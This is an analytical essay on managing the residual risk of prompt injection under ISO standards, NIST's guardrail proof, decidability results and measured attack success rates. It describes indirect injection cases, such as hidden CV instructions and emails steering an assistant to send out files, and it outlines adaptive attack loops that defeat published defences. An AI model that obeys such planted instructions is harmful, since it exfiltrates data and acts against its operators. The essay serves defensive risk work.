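# Cyber risk management standards for AI systems and the residual risk of attacks that cannot be eliminated

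## Security risk management and the attacks that remain

In security risk management, an organisation works out what attackers could do to its systems, decides how much risk it can accept, and takes measures against the rest. The field has a settled vocabulary and a set of international standards, most of which were developed before large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots and automated assistants, came into common use. These models are vulnerable to prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Developers can make such attacks rarer and less harmful, but no known measure eliminates them in general-purpose models.

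Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. A control is a technical or organisational measure that reduces the likelihood or harm of an attack, such as a password rule or an email filter. In ordinary software, most residual risk comes from undiscovered or unrepaired faults. With prompt injection, an organisation can remain vulnerable even when it knows about the weakness and has applied every available control.

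### The risk management cycle

The conventional procedure comes from three documents. *Risk management* (ISO 31000, 2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives guidance for any organisation and any kind of risk. ISO is now revising it, and comments on the committee draft closed on 1 March 2026. The other two documents belong to a series on information security that ISO publishes with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC 27001, 2022) sets the requirements an organisation must meet to claim conformity. ISO/IEC 27005 (2022), a guide under the same main title, explains how to carry out the risk work that 27001 requires, and ISO describes it as an adaptation of ISO 31000 to information security.

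Before looking for risks, the organisation sets criteria for what counts as a serious consequence, how it will measure likelihood, and how much risk it will take, which is its risk tolerance. A related term in 27005, risk appetite, means the amount and type of risk an organisation is willing to pursue or retain. Because 27001 sets no ceiling on risk tolerance, two firms can both conform while bearing very different risks.

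The organization then identifies risks, including those whose sources it does not control. ISO 27001 also requires it to name a risk owner at this stage, before anyone has chosen a remedy. A risk owner is the person or body accountable for a risk and authorized to accept whatever risk remains after the remedy.

The next step is to analyze the consequence and likelihood of each risk. If a firm has lost about five laptops a year for a decade, it can estimate the likelihood from its own records and the consequence from the contents of the disks. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an assessment of the "realistic likelihood" of each risk, using a method that gives consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. ISO 31000 is less strict. It states that highly uncertain events can be difficult to quantify, recommends combining techniques where the consequences are severe, and advises analysts to consider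 how confident they are and how well the existing controls work.

The firm next evaluates the risk by comparing the result with the criteria it set at the start. It may decide to do nothing more, keep its existing controls, analyse the risk further, look for a treatment, or reconsider the objective that created the risk.

Risk treatment is the choice to avoid, reduce, share or accept a risk. An organisation avoids a risk by giving up the activity that creates it, and reduces a risk by lowering its likelihood or consequence. For example, the firm with the missing laptops encrypts its disks so that a theft no longer exposes its customer list. Sharing usually means a contract or an insurance policy. ISO 31000 also lists removing the source of the risk. After each treatment, the organisation checks whether it worked and treats the risk again if too much remains. ISO/IEC 27005 also allows it to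 redo the assessment with a different scope or better expertise.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires the organisation to have risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risks, and to keep records of the process. ISO/IEC 27005 defines acceptance as an informed decision to take a particular risk, so approval from someone who does not understand the risk does not meet the definition. It also notes that residual risk can include risk that nobody has identified, so a decision to accept it can be informed only to a degree.

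Risk acceptance is also temporary, and ISO/IEC 27005 defines risk retention that way. ISO/IEC 27001 calls for a new assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. ISO/IEC 27005 describes a slow strategic cycle for reviewing the organisation's assets, threats and surroundings, and a faster operational cycle for updating individual scenarios.

ISO 31000 has one sentence on risks for which no treatment exists or the available treatments do too little. It recommends that the organisation record the risk and keep it under ongoing review, but does not tell the organisation to stop the activity. Whether to continue depends on the risk criteria and the risk owner. An organisation can therefore follow the procedure exactly and still be running a system with a large, properly documented risk.

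ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for a management system that governs how an organisation develops and uses AI, and ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on applying the ISO 31000 process to AI-specific risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that both primarily address narrow AI and that such standards largely predate general-purpose models.

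Ziosi and colleagues, who write more about safety than security, also avoid the term "risk treatment". They prefer "mitigation" because treatment includes transferring or accepting a risk, neither of which reduces the harm. The same reasoning applies to security. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in practice means the objectives of the organisation managing the risk. A company can accept the risk that its own system leaks customers' letters without the agreement of those customers, who would bear part of the loss. Under ISO 31000, the company should consider its obligations and the views of those affected when it sets its criteria, but the people affected have no veto.

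### SQL injection and prompt injection

Much business software uses SQL to communicate with its databases. For example, a web page that looks up an order builds a database command around the number a visitor types. If the program pastes the visitor's text directly into the command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a number, and the database will run it. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* lists stolen data, destroyed data and denial of service among the possible results.

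Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database engine a command with a placeholder for the order number, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The engine treats that text only as a value, so nothing the visitor types can become an instruction.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in the post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that many people with web security experience think prompt injection is the same kind of fault as SQL injection. The mistake is easy to make because in both attacks, data acts as an instruction. In the post's example, a recruiter's system instructs a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements, and one candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is called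 indirect prompt injection because the attacker never touches the system and instead plants the text in content that the model processes for someone else.

A language model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, x₁, …, xₜ, which are words or pieces of words. From that sequence it computes a probability for every possible next token, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV are both part of this sequence, and the formula has no separate place for commands. Developers do label the parts, for instance with a marker that opens the user's turn, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence. Training can make the output depend more on the text behind one marker than on the text behind another, but it cannot guarantee that the model will treat the CV only as data, as a parameterised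 query does for a database's input.

David C lists three lines of research: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize instructions over any text in the data that resembles an instruction, and marking for the model which text is data. By this account, all three impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

The post therefore compares a language model to a confused deputy, which in computer security is a program with high privileges that an attacker with low privileges tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose authority is behind each request. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it cannot make that check reliably when the authority and the request reach it as the same kind of text.

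In some passages of the post, David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, but in others tells risk owners without qualification that they will have a residual risk and no product will remove it. The argument from the next token supports the cautious version, because it concerns current models. It leaves open whether some future design could have a real boundary, or whether ordinary software around a deceived model could keep the damage small. A claim about every possible set of guardrails (rules, filters or trained constraints meant to stop unwanted inputs, outputs or actions) would need a formal proof, such as the one the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has put forward. The cautious version is enough for an organisation deciding what to deploy this year, because the models on offer are the ones David C describes.

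### One flaw and a whole class of attack

Prompt injection belongs to a larger group of attacks on systems that learn from data. In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it, for example by changing a malicious file so that it gets past a malware detector but still does its damage. In data poisoning, the attacker plants malicious material in the training data to change how the model behaves. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model large numbers of queries and uses the answers to build a copy of it or recover some of its internals. Defences exist against all of these attacks and make them harder, but none works in every case.

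Fixing individual flaws does not always eliminate the class of attack they belong to. A flaw is one route into one system, such as a particular box on a web page or a particular wording of an email that a particular assistant follows. Suppliers can and should fix such flaws. A company that has repaired all its queries has no SQL injection left, because a repaired query stays safe against every input. Repairs for prompt injection do not add up in the same way. A developer can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but as David C points out, an attacker has endless ways to reword it. A supplier can therefore truthfully announce that it has fixed a prompt injection flaw while its customers remain exposed to the next wording.

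A class of attack can persist for decades even when a fix exists. SQL injection first appeared in print in the 1990s, and by David C's account the attacks peaked around 2010. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C fears a similar wave of prompt injection attacks as companies build language models into most of their applications. The decline of SQL injection is less reassuring for language models, because those defaults spread a fix that worked and prompt injection has no equivalent.

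### An email assistant in the risk register

A company might give its staff an email assistant that can read incoming mail, search internal files and send messages. The assistant is an agent, a system in which a model uses tools to act. The company is the operator, which deploys the assistant and keeps it running. Another firm, the developer, makes the model. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send text to the model by emailing that employee.

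The company keeps a risk register, which lists each risk with its treatment and owner. It has also just found an ordinary SQL flaw on its website's order page. The two entries might read as follows.

| Field | SQL flaw in the order page | Prompt injection against the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A visitor types database commands into the order-number box and reads other customers' records | An outsider's email leads the assistant to search internal files and send out what it finds |
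| Weakness | One query that pastes visitors' text into a command | A model that takes in instructions and mail as one sequence of tokens |
| Consequence | Theft or alteration of the customer database | Whatever an outsider could do with the assistant's access to files and outgoing mail |
| Likelihood | High until repair, then practically nil for this query | No stable figure; it varies with the wording, the attacker's persistence and the version of the model |
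| Treatment | Rewrite the query with parameters | Filters and marking of outside text; narrower access; a person's approval before sending |
| Evidence that it works | Inspection of the code | Tests, which cover only the attacks that somebody tried |
| Residual risk | Similar queries that the reviewers missed | The same risk at a lower level that nobody can state exactly |
| Risk owner | Head of web services | Head of the department that uses the assistant, who cannot change the model |
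| Status | Closed on the day of repair | Open, with a date for the next review |

The consequence is the easiest of the assistant's fields to fill in. David C suggests assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. The company can work that out from its own list of permissions, without knowing anything about language models. It can also reduce the worst case by removing permissions, such as the ability to send mail outside the company.

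The usual method fails at estimating likelihood. The laptop firm could count past thefts, because next year's thieves will probably behave much like last year's. An email attacker can try one wording after another until something works, so past failures are a poor guide to the next attempt. Attackers of the order page can experiment just as freely, but after the repair their persistence no longer matters. The company could still write "medium" in the likelihood field, as in many registers, but it would then struggle to meet 27001's requirement for consistent and comparable results. Two assessors acting in good faith could reach different answers if they used different test emails, or if one tested last month's model and the other this month's.

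Treatment looks familiar at first, though the assistant's cell lists several controls where the order page's lists one. But the company cannot remove the source of the risk, because the source is the way the model works and the company wants the model. It can still avoid the risk by deciding that this assistant will not read mail from strangers, or will read it without any access to files. Computer Weekly treats giving up language models altogether as no longer realistic, which may be true for the economy as a whole but does not stop one company from restricting one assistant. David C also writes that where security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the use may be a poor one for a language model. However, an email assistant cut off from outside mail or from the files loses much of what the company bought it for.

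The remaining risk is hard for its owner to sign off because ISO 31000 expects decision makers to know both its nature and its extent. The head of department can learn its nature in an afternoon, but the likelihood field has no figure from which to judge its extent. The owner can knowingly accept only a stated worst case, a set of controls, and the results of particular tests on a particular version of the model. An entry that records these, along with the conditions under which the company would switch the assistant off, shows what the owner is accepting more clearly than a rating of "medium" alone.

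The review date has a similar weakness. Under 27001, a significant change calls for a new assessment. The company makes changes to the order page itself, so it knows when they happen. The assistant's risk can change overnight when the developer updates the model or someone publishes a new way of wording an attack, and neither event appears in the company's change log. One of the reference controls in 27001 requires an organisation to monitor and manage changes in its suppliers' services and security practices, but for the assistant, this control depends on how reliably the developer announces its changes.

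## NIST's proof that guardrails cannot be complete

David C's argument about tokens concerns current language models and leaves open whether guardrails around such a model could stop every attack. On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that some prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails, so an attacker only has to find it. If that is right, no purchase or upgrade will ever bring the residual risk to zero. However, the mathematics supports a narrower claim, and the argument that prompt injection cannot be eliminated rests mostly on other grounds.

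Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, wrote the proof. He first circulated it as a preprint, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and then published the article under the same title in *IEEE Security & Privacy* (Vassilev, 2026), a journal that NIST describes as peer-reviewed. Three later preprints reach related results by a different method and help to show what his proof establishes.

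### From Gödel's theorem to guardrails

Vassilev starts with an organisation that hosts a language model and has a policy on what users may ask it. The system should block every prompt the policy forbids, and a user who gets a forbidden request through has jailbroken it. His analysis concerns attacks through the main prompt rather than indirect injections like the one in the recruiter's CV, although he mentions retrieved documents.

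He groups all the guardrails together as a "checker", whether they clean the training data, train the model to refuse, or filter its inputs and outputs. The checker receives a statement, such as "this prompt is forbidden", and a proposed proof. It accepts if the statement is true and it can verify the proof.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. Logicians call a system complete if it can prove every truth in its field, so Gödel's result is an incompleteness theorem. Vassilev uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most long strings have no such shortcut. Chaitin showed that a fixed system of proof cannot establish, beyond a certain limit, that a particular string needs a long program. In Vassilev's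 adaptation, the guardrails take the place of the mathematical rules:

1. The set of forbidden prompts is infinite. If it had a longest member, an attacker could put a harmless sentence in front of it, add "ignore this", and so produce a longer one.
2. Choose a number n, and let T(x) be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. T(x) is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x.
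3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T(x). The number n takes up about log₂ n bits of this program, and the rest has a fixed length c. If c is 5,000 bits and n is 10,000, the program has about 5,014 bits.
4. If this program ever output a prompt x, then a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and T(x) would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements, so the search never succeeds.
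5. Infinitely many of the statements T(x) are true, and the checker can verify none of them.

Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This step takes one sentence in the preprint and is the weak point of the argument. The checker cannot verify how long a program must be to output x, but a guardrail only has to determine whether x is forbidden, and the proof does not show that this is impossible. The program in step 3 even goes through the forbidden prompts up to each length, which is possible only if it can recognise them. A guardrail with the same ability could block them all.

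Vassilev's theorem also doesn't require the guardrail to let legitimate requests through. Any correct impossibility claim needs this requirement, because a guardrail that refuses every prompt is finite and no attack gets past it.

His informal argument is more persuasive. A request to show how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief, and it may not be possible to tell which from the wording alone. A finite set of rules must also cover a practically unlimited number of ways to phrase a harmful request. This is a good reason to expect failures, but it doesn't prove that they must occur.

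### Exact guards and decidable policies

The later preprints depend on the idea of a decidable set. A set is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly answers whether a given item belongs to it. The set of even numbers is decidable, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the set of programs that eventually stop running is not. If a program stops, running it will eventually show this, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop.

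In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) apply this to a guard that inspects a model's outputs. They call a guard sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. They prove that when a model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable.

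If the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, a guard can run the deciding algorithm on each output. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether a string w is forbidden by searching through prompts and random settings until the model produces w, then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. If the set is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could correct a finite number with a table and so build an exact guard.

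A ban on listed phrases is decidable because software can search the text for them, but a ban on programs that would perform a harmful action when run is not. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been unresolved since the eighteenth century. In Pérez-Acle's tests, the program ran for a million steps without performing the forbidden action.

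Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, find the same limit for agents that ask a computer to run code. They start with one dangerous program and count every program that computes the same thing as dangerous too. No algorithm can block all of these programs and no others. A finite blocklist cannot catch them all either, because a programmer can rewrite any program in infinitely many ways without changing what it computes.

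Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper with two rulebooks, one listing permitted programs and the other listing forbidden ones. A machine must be able to check the evidence for every entry. An observer can confirm that a program has broken a rule such as "never perform this action" by watching it run, but no rulebook of this kind can include every safe program.

The papers use "sound" and "complete" differently. Pérez-Acle calls a rulebook sound if it contains no wrong entries and complete if it leaves nothing out. When the rulebook is a blocklist, this reverses Franco and Gershenson's usage.

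| Source | Blocks everything forbidden | Blocks nothing permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Amer and colleagues | Sound | Permissive |
| Franco and Gershenson | Sound | Complete |
| Pérez-Acle, list of permitted programs | Sound | Complete |
| Pérez-Acle, list of forbidden programs | Complete | Sound |

"Sound" here means that a guard blocks everything forbidden, and "exact" means that it also passes everything permitted.

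These three preprints carry less weight than journal articles, but they rely on old, well-established theorems. Amer and colleagues also cite earlier peer-reviewed work, including a 2006 article by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider about which security policies a program can enforce by analysing code, and a 2024 conference paper by Glukhov and colleagues about censoring model outputs.

### An allow-list for the email assistant

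The company with the email assistant wants to stop it from sending confidential files to outsiders. Suppose the assistant drafts 100 messages in a day. The staff want 97 of them, 90 to addresses on an approved list and seven to new customers. An attacker's instructions produced the other three, two to an outside account and one to a colleague on the list.

A guard that blocks all outgoing mail is sound but useless, because it stops the 97 wanted messages along with the three malicious ones. An allow-list of recipients passes 91 messages and blocks nine. If the policy is "send mail only to approved addresses", this guard makes no mistakes, and comparing an address with a list is easy to check. But it makes eight mistakes if the goal is to send the mail the company wants and stop the rest, because it blocks seven messages to new customers and lets one malicious message reach a colleague. The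 company could send the nine blocked messages to a person for approval.

The allow-list is exact because the company has replaced a policy about what messages mean with one about where they go. Amer and colleagues prove a general version of this for monitors, which observe a program's actions as it runs and can stop it. If the company can name the harmful actions, and the monitor can observe and stop every action, the monitor can be exact by stopping the program before a harmful action. If a violation depends on what a message says, the monitor has to evaluate the content before delivery, which brings back the original difficulty.

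A gatekeeper can be useful without classifying everything correctly. Pérez-Acle writes the requirement as O ⊆ A ⊆ P, where O is what the gatekeeper must admit, A is what it does admit, and P is everything permitted. The gatekeeper may therefore reject some permitted programs. He cites the verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. Agent designs such as CaMeL place similar limits around the model.

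However, the limits have to cover every route. Franco and Gershenson show that an allow-list of tools gives little protection if one of the tools is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass it a forbidden program as data. They also construct pairs of agents that are safe alone but dangerous together, because a message from one triggers a harmful request by the other. An approved address could belong to another firm's agent, and the company's monitor would not see what that agent did next.

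### Finite systems and the frequency of attacks

The impossibility results assume that outputs can be arbitrarily long or that programs can run forever, but deployed systems limit both. Amer and colleagues point out that if outputs have a maximum length, the set of forbidden outputs is finite, so an exact guard exists because a lookup table can identify every forbidden output. Vassilev's second theorem covers models with a finite context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. But the unprovable statement in that theorem is again about program length, so the theorem does not rule out an exact guard.

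For finite systems, the obstacle is the amount of testing or computation required. Vassilev notes that no organisation could test every prompt that fits into a modern context window. Franco and Gershenson calculate that if an agent's context holds L entries, each a whole number from 0 to B, a tester who can only observe the agent's behaviour may have to examine (B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1 different contexts. With two possible values and 100 entries, that is more than 10³⁰. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for T steps, a checker that is always right must spend roughly T steps on some of them, so it can't reliably be faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains any damage.

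Pérez-Acle tested how often these worst cases arise. Of 2.2 million short random programs he sampled, about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs that were 24 instructions long, the greatest length he tried. Running them for 128 steps missed none. For each of eight checkers, he then wrote a program designed to get the checker's verdict on that program and do the opposite. Only the checker that ran the program for the whole time limit was right.

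Random programs are a poor model of hostile emails, so the experiment does not predict how often attacks on real products succeed. The theorems do not predict this either, because they concern the number of possible strings and programs, not how often anyone uses them. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, a sound guard can block permitted outputs as rarely as one likes by passing a long enough list of common permitted outputs and blocking everything else. Attackers do not keep to a fixed pattern of use, so measuring their success rates requires repeated attacks on actual systems.

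### Prompt injection without the theorem

The NCSC's warning and NIST's proof do not depend on each other. David C's argument rests on the architecture of current models, so it would no longer apply if someone built a capable model with a real boundary between instructions and data. The undecidability results would still hold for such a model, because they apply to any guard that runs on a computer.

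A system can sometimes be designed so that it doesn't depend on answering an undecidable question. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute, so a perfect general checker of program behaviour is impossible. Parameterised queries still eliminated SQL injection wherever programmers used them, without anyone having to decide whether a visitor's text was malicious.

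Current language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which is the better reason to expect prompt injection to remain. One theorem by Amer and colleagues covers messages that lead a recipient to a harmful action, but it assumes that the recipient carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that reading documents does not by itself make an agent such a recipient, and that the agent's susceptibility to prompt injection is a separate claim.

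The theorems also cannot be used to show that a particular product is insecure. For example, an assistant that can read mail but cannot send anything out cannot email a customer file to a stranger, whatever hidden instructions it receives. It may still mislead the employee who reads its summary, but that is a separate risk and is treated differently.

### Continuous monitoring and the risk register

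NIST concludes from the proof that developers and operators should stop treating security as a job they finish before release. In its "continuous monitor and update" model, red teams (groups who attack a system on its owner's behalf) keep looking for new adversarial prompts, and the developer updates the guardrails to block what they find. Organisations also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev's stated aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

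NIST's model goes further than the periodic reassessment in ISO/IEC 27001 by making the search for attacks permanent, which suits the email assistant because its risk keeps changing. The advice is sensible whether or not the proof holds, but the proof does not show that updates will make attacks difficult. Vassilev argues that new rules make the attacker's task harder because prompts that worked against the old policy may fail against the new one. However, an attacker who can easily reword a blocked prompt may not be set back much. Limiting the damage is the more dependable part of the model because defenders don't have to find the prompt first.

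The decidability results are more directly useful when a company writes its requirements. Whether an assistant meets a contract clause to "never disclose confidential information" depends on what the text means, so no supplier can credibly guarantee it by inspecting text alone. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate instead, together with the expected use and the kind of attacker. The company can still demand an exact limit on named actions, such as sending mail to an unapproved address. Amer and colleagues also reject impossibility as an excuse. Even without a general guarantee, a supplier is still responsible for a weak control, and the risk owner still has to decide how much risk to accept.

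They give a lower bound on the expected loss per use, α × σ × λ. Here α is the probability that a use comes from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the minimum loss when that happens. Suppose one in 10,000 emails is an attack, one attack in 20 succeeds, and each success costs at least £50,000. Attacks then succeed on only five emails in a million, but the expected loss is still at least 25 pence per email, or £500 a day for a company that receives 2,000. The company can estimate λ from the assistant's permissions, but it cannot derive α or σ from any theorem, and an attacker can raise α by sending more mail.

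## Measuring the remaining risk by repeated attack

The probability that an attack gets past the email assistant's guard has to be measured by testing. People or programs attack the system many times and count how often they reach their goal. The resulting attack success rate depends heavily on who chooses the attacks, and it can be calculated per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the share of individual attacks that succeed. The per-scenario rate is the share of test situations, such as one task with one hostile document, in which at least one of a permitted number of attempts succeeds.

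### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% against most of them.

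The designers of the defences had mostly relied on static tests or on generic attack programs with little computing power. A static test replays a fixed list of attacks that worked on an earlier model. An adaptive attacker watches how the defence responds and changes the attack accordingly. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker proposes a text, scores how close it came to succeeding, selects the most promising attempts and updates the method. They ran this loop in four ways. A gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to change. A reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work. In the search attack, one model rewrites earlier attempts while another scores them from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth method was a competition for human attackers.

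| Type of defence | How it works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, repeats the user's request, or adds a protective instruction | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more; 71% for PIGuard |
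| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly cannot anticipate | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel; up to 95% for MELON |

The designers of MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks for agents. The search attack reached 96% on a subset of the same tasks. AgentDojo's standard static attack never worked against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with or without a defence, so a company that ran only that test would have concluded the model needed no protection. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model and in 47% to 81% when Nasr and colleagues added a defence.

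PIGuard resisted the attacks better than the other filters, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, from 74% to 39%.

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search program attacked, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison slightly favors the humans because it pools all their attempts but gives the program a single run. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%. The success rate per submission can also be much lower than the rate per scenario. When Prompt Sandwiching protected GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked, but contestants still beat the challenge.

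The search program could read the agent's outputs and, where there was a filter, the filter's confidence score. A stranger sending email sees neither, but can rent the same model and practise on it in private. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because these designs guarantee that the attacks would fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore concern defences that depend on a model resisting or recognising an attack.

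### Rates for models released in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an internal test of indirect prompt injection in which an automated attacker, GPT-Red, hides instructions in third-party content. Astra resisted the attacks on 99.79% of queries, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so part of this improvement may come from familiarity with the attacker.

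The other figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions and sells testing tools. It used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions and counted harmful actions such as stealing or destroying data, compromising a system or moving money without authority. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol.

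Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, also uses a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's attack success rates, which were 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3% within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst at 94.3%. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan pays for its public assessments and controls the conclusions, though it also works with the companies it assesses.

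*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, adapts attacks that the company's researchers found in real products to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It tests for outcomes such as data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. PromptArmor reports results at k = 5, which in this kind of test normally means five attempts per case.

| Source of the figures | Attempts | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
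|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | – | 2.0% | – | 20.0% |
| OpenAI, Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | – | – | 8.5% | 27.0% |
| iAfrica, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | – | – | – |
| PromptArmor | 5 | 4.3% | 10.0% | 7.6% | 33.3% |

Sol appears in three rows with three different rates, two of them from benchmarks by the same company. The two developers may have used different attacks, settings or versions of Sol. Opus 5 did worse against five attempts on PromptArmor's tasks than against 15 on Gray Swan's. PromptArmor ranks it below Astra, but the margins of error are about four percentage points either way, so that ranking could be due to chance.

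Even the ranking of models can depend on the test. Sol was the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models on Gray Swan's benchmark. In OpenAI's own indirect tests it was the least robust, with attacks succeeding 3.77% of the time, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

The success rate of attacks depends on the safeguards and the kind of work at least as much as on the model. VentureBeat reported from the system card that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent, running on Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning, succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. It also reported system card results for the older Opus 4.6, where none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% succeeded on the first attempt when the model operated a graphical interface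 without safeguards. An operator who connects the model to its mail server without safeguards may see a higher success rate than the developer measured with every safeguard on.

### From a rate to a probability

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects any other. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

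A rate of 1% is a realistic starting point, because Anthropic has reported that figure against an adaptive attacker who combined known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it as still a meaningful risk. At p = 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, 63% within 100, and 95% within 300.

Measured rates do not follow this curve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that Gray Swan measured attack success rates for that 2025 model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and more than 99% after 100.

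One reason is that scenarios differ in how vulnerable they are. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in ten scenarios and never in 90 others. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each scenario would produce at least one success in about 63 of them. The attacker would actually succeed in only about ten. Similar attacks also tend to fail together, because a model that ignores one wording will probably ignore a close paraphrase.

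The formula can overestimate the risk from a fixed list of attacks, but it can greatly underestimate the risk from a determined attacker who learns from failed attempts. Early failures show which approaches come close, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. Given GPT-5 Mini's static rate of zero, the formula would have predicted no successes however long the attacker tried, but the search program succeeded in three-quarters of scenarios.

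### Zero successes

Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is therefore about 1%. For any large number of trials n without a success, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a company needs about 30,000 independent trials without a success to support a claim that the rate is at most one in 10,000.

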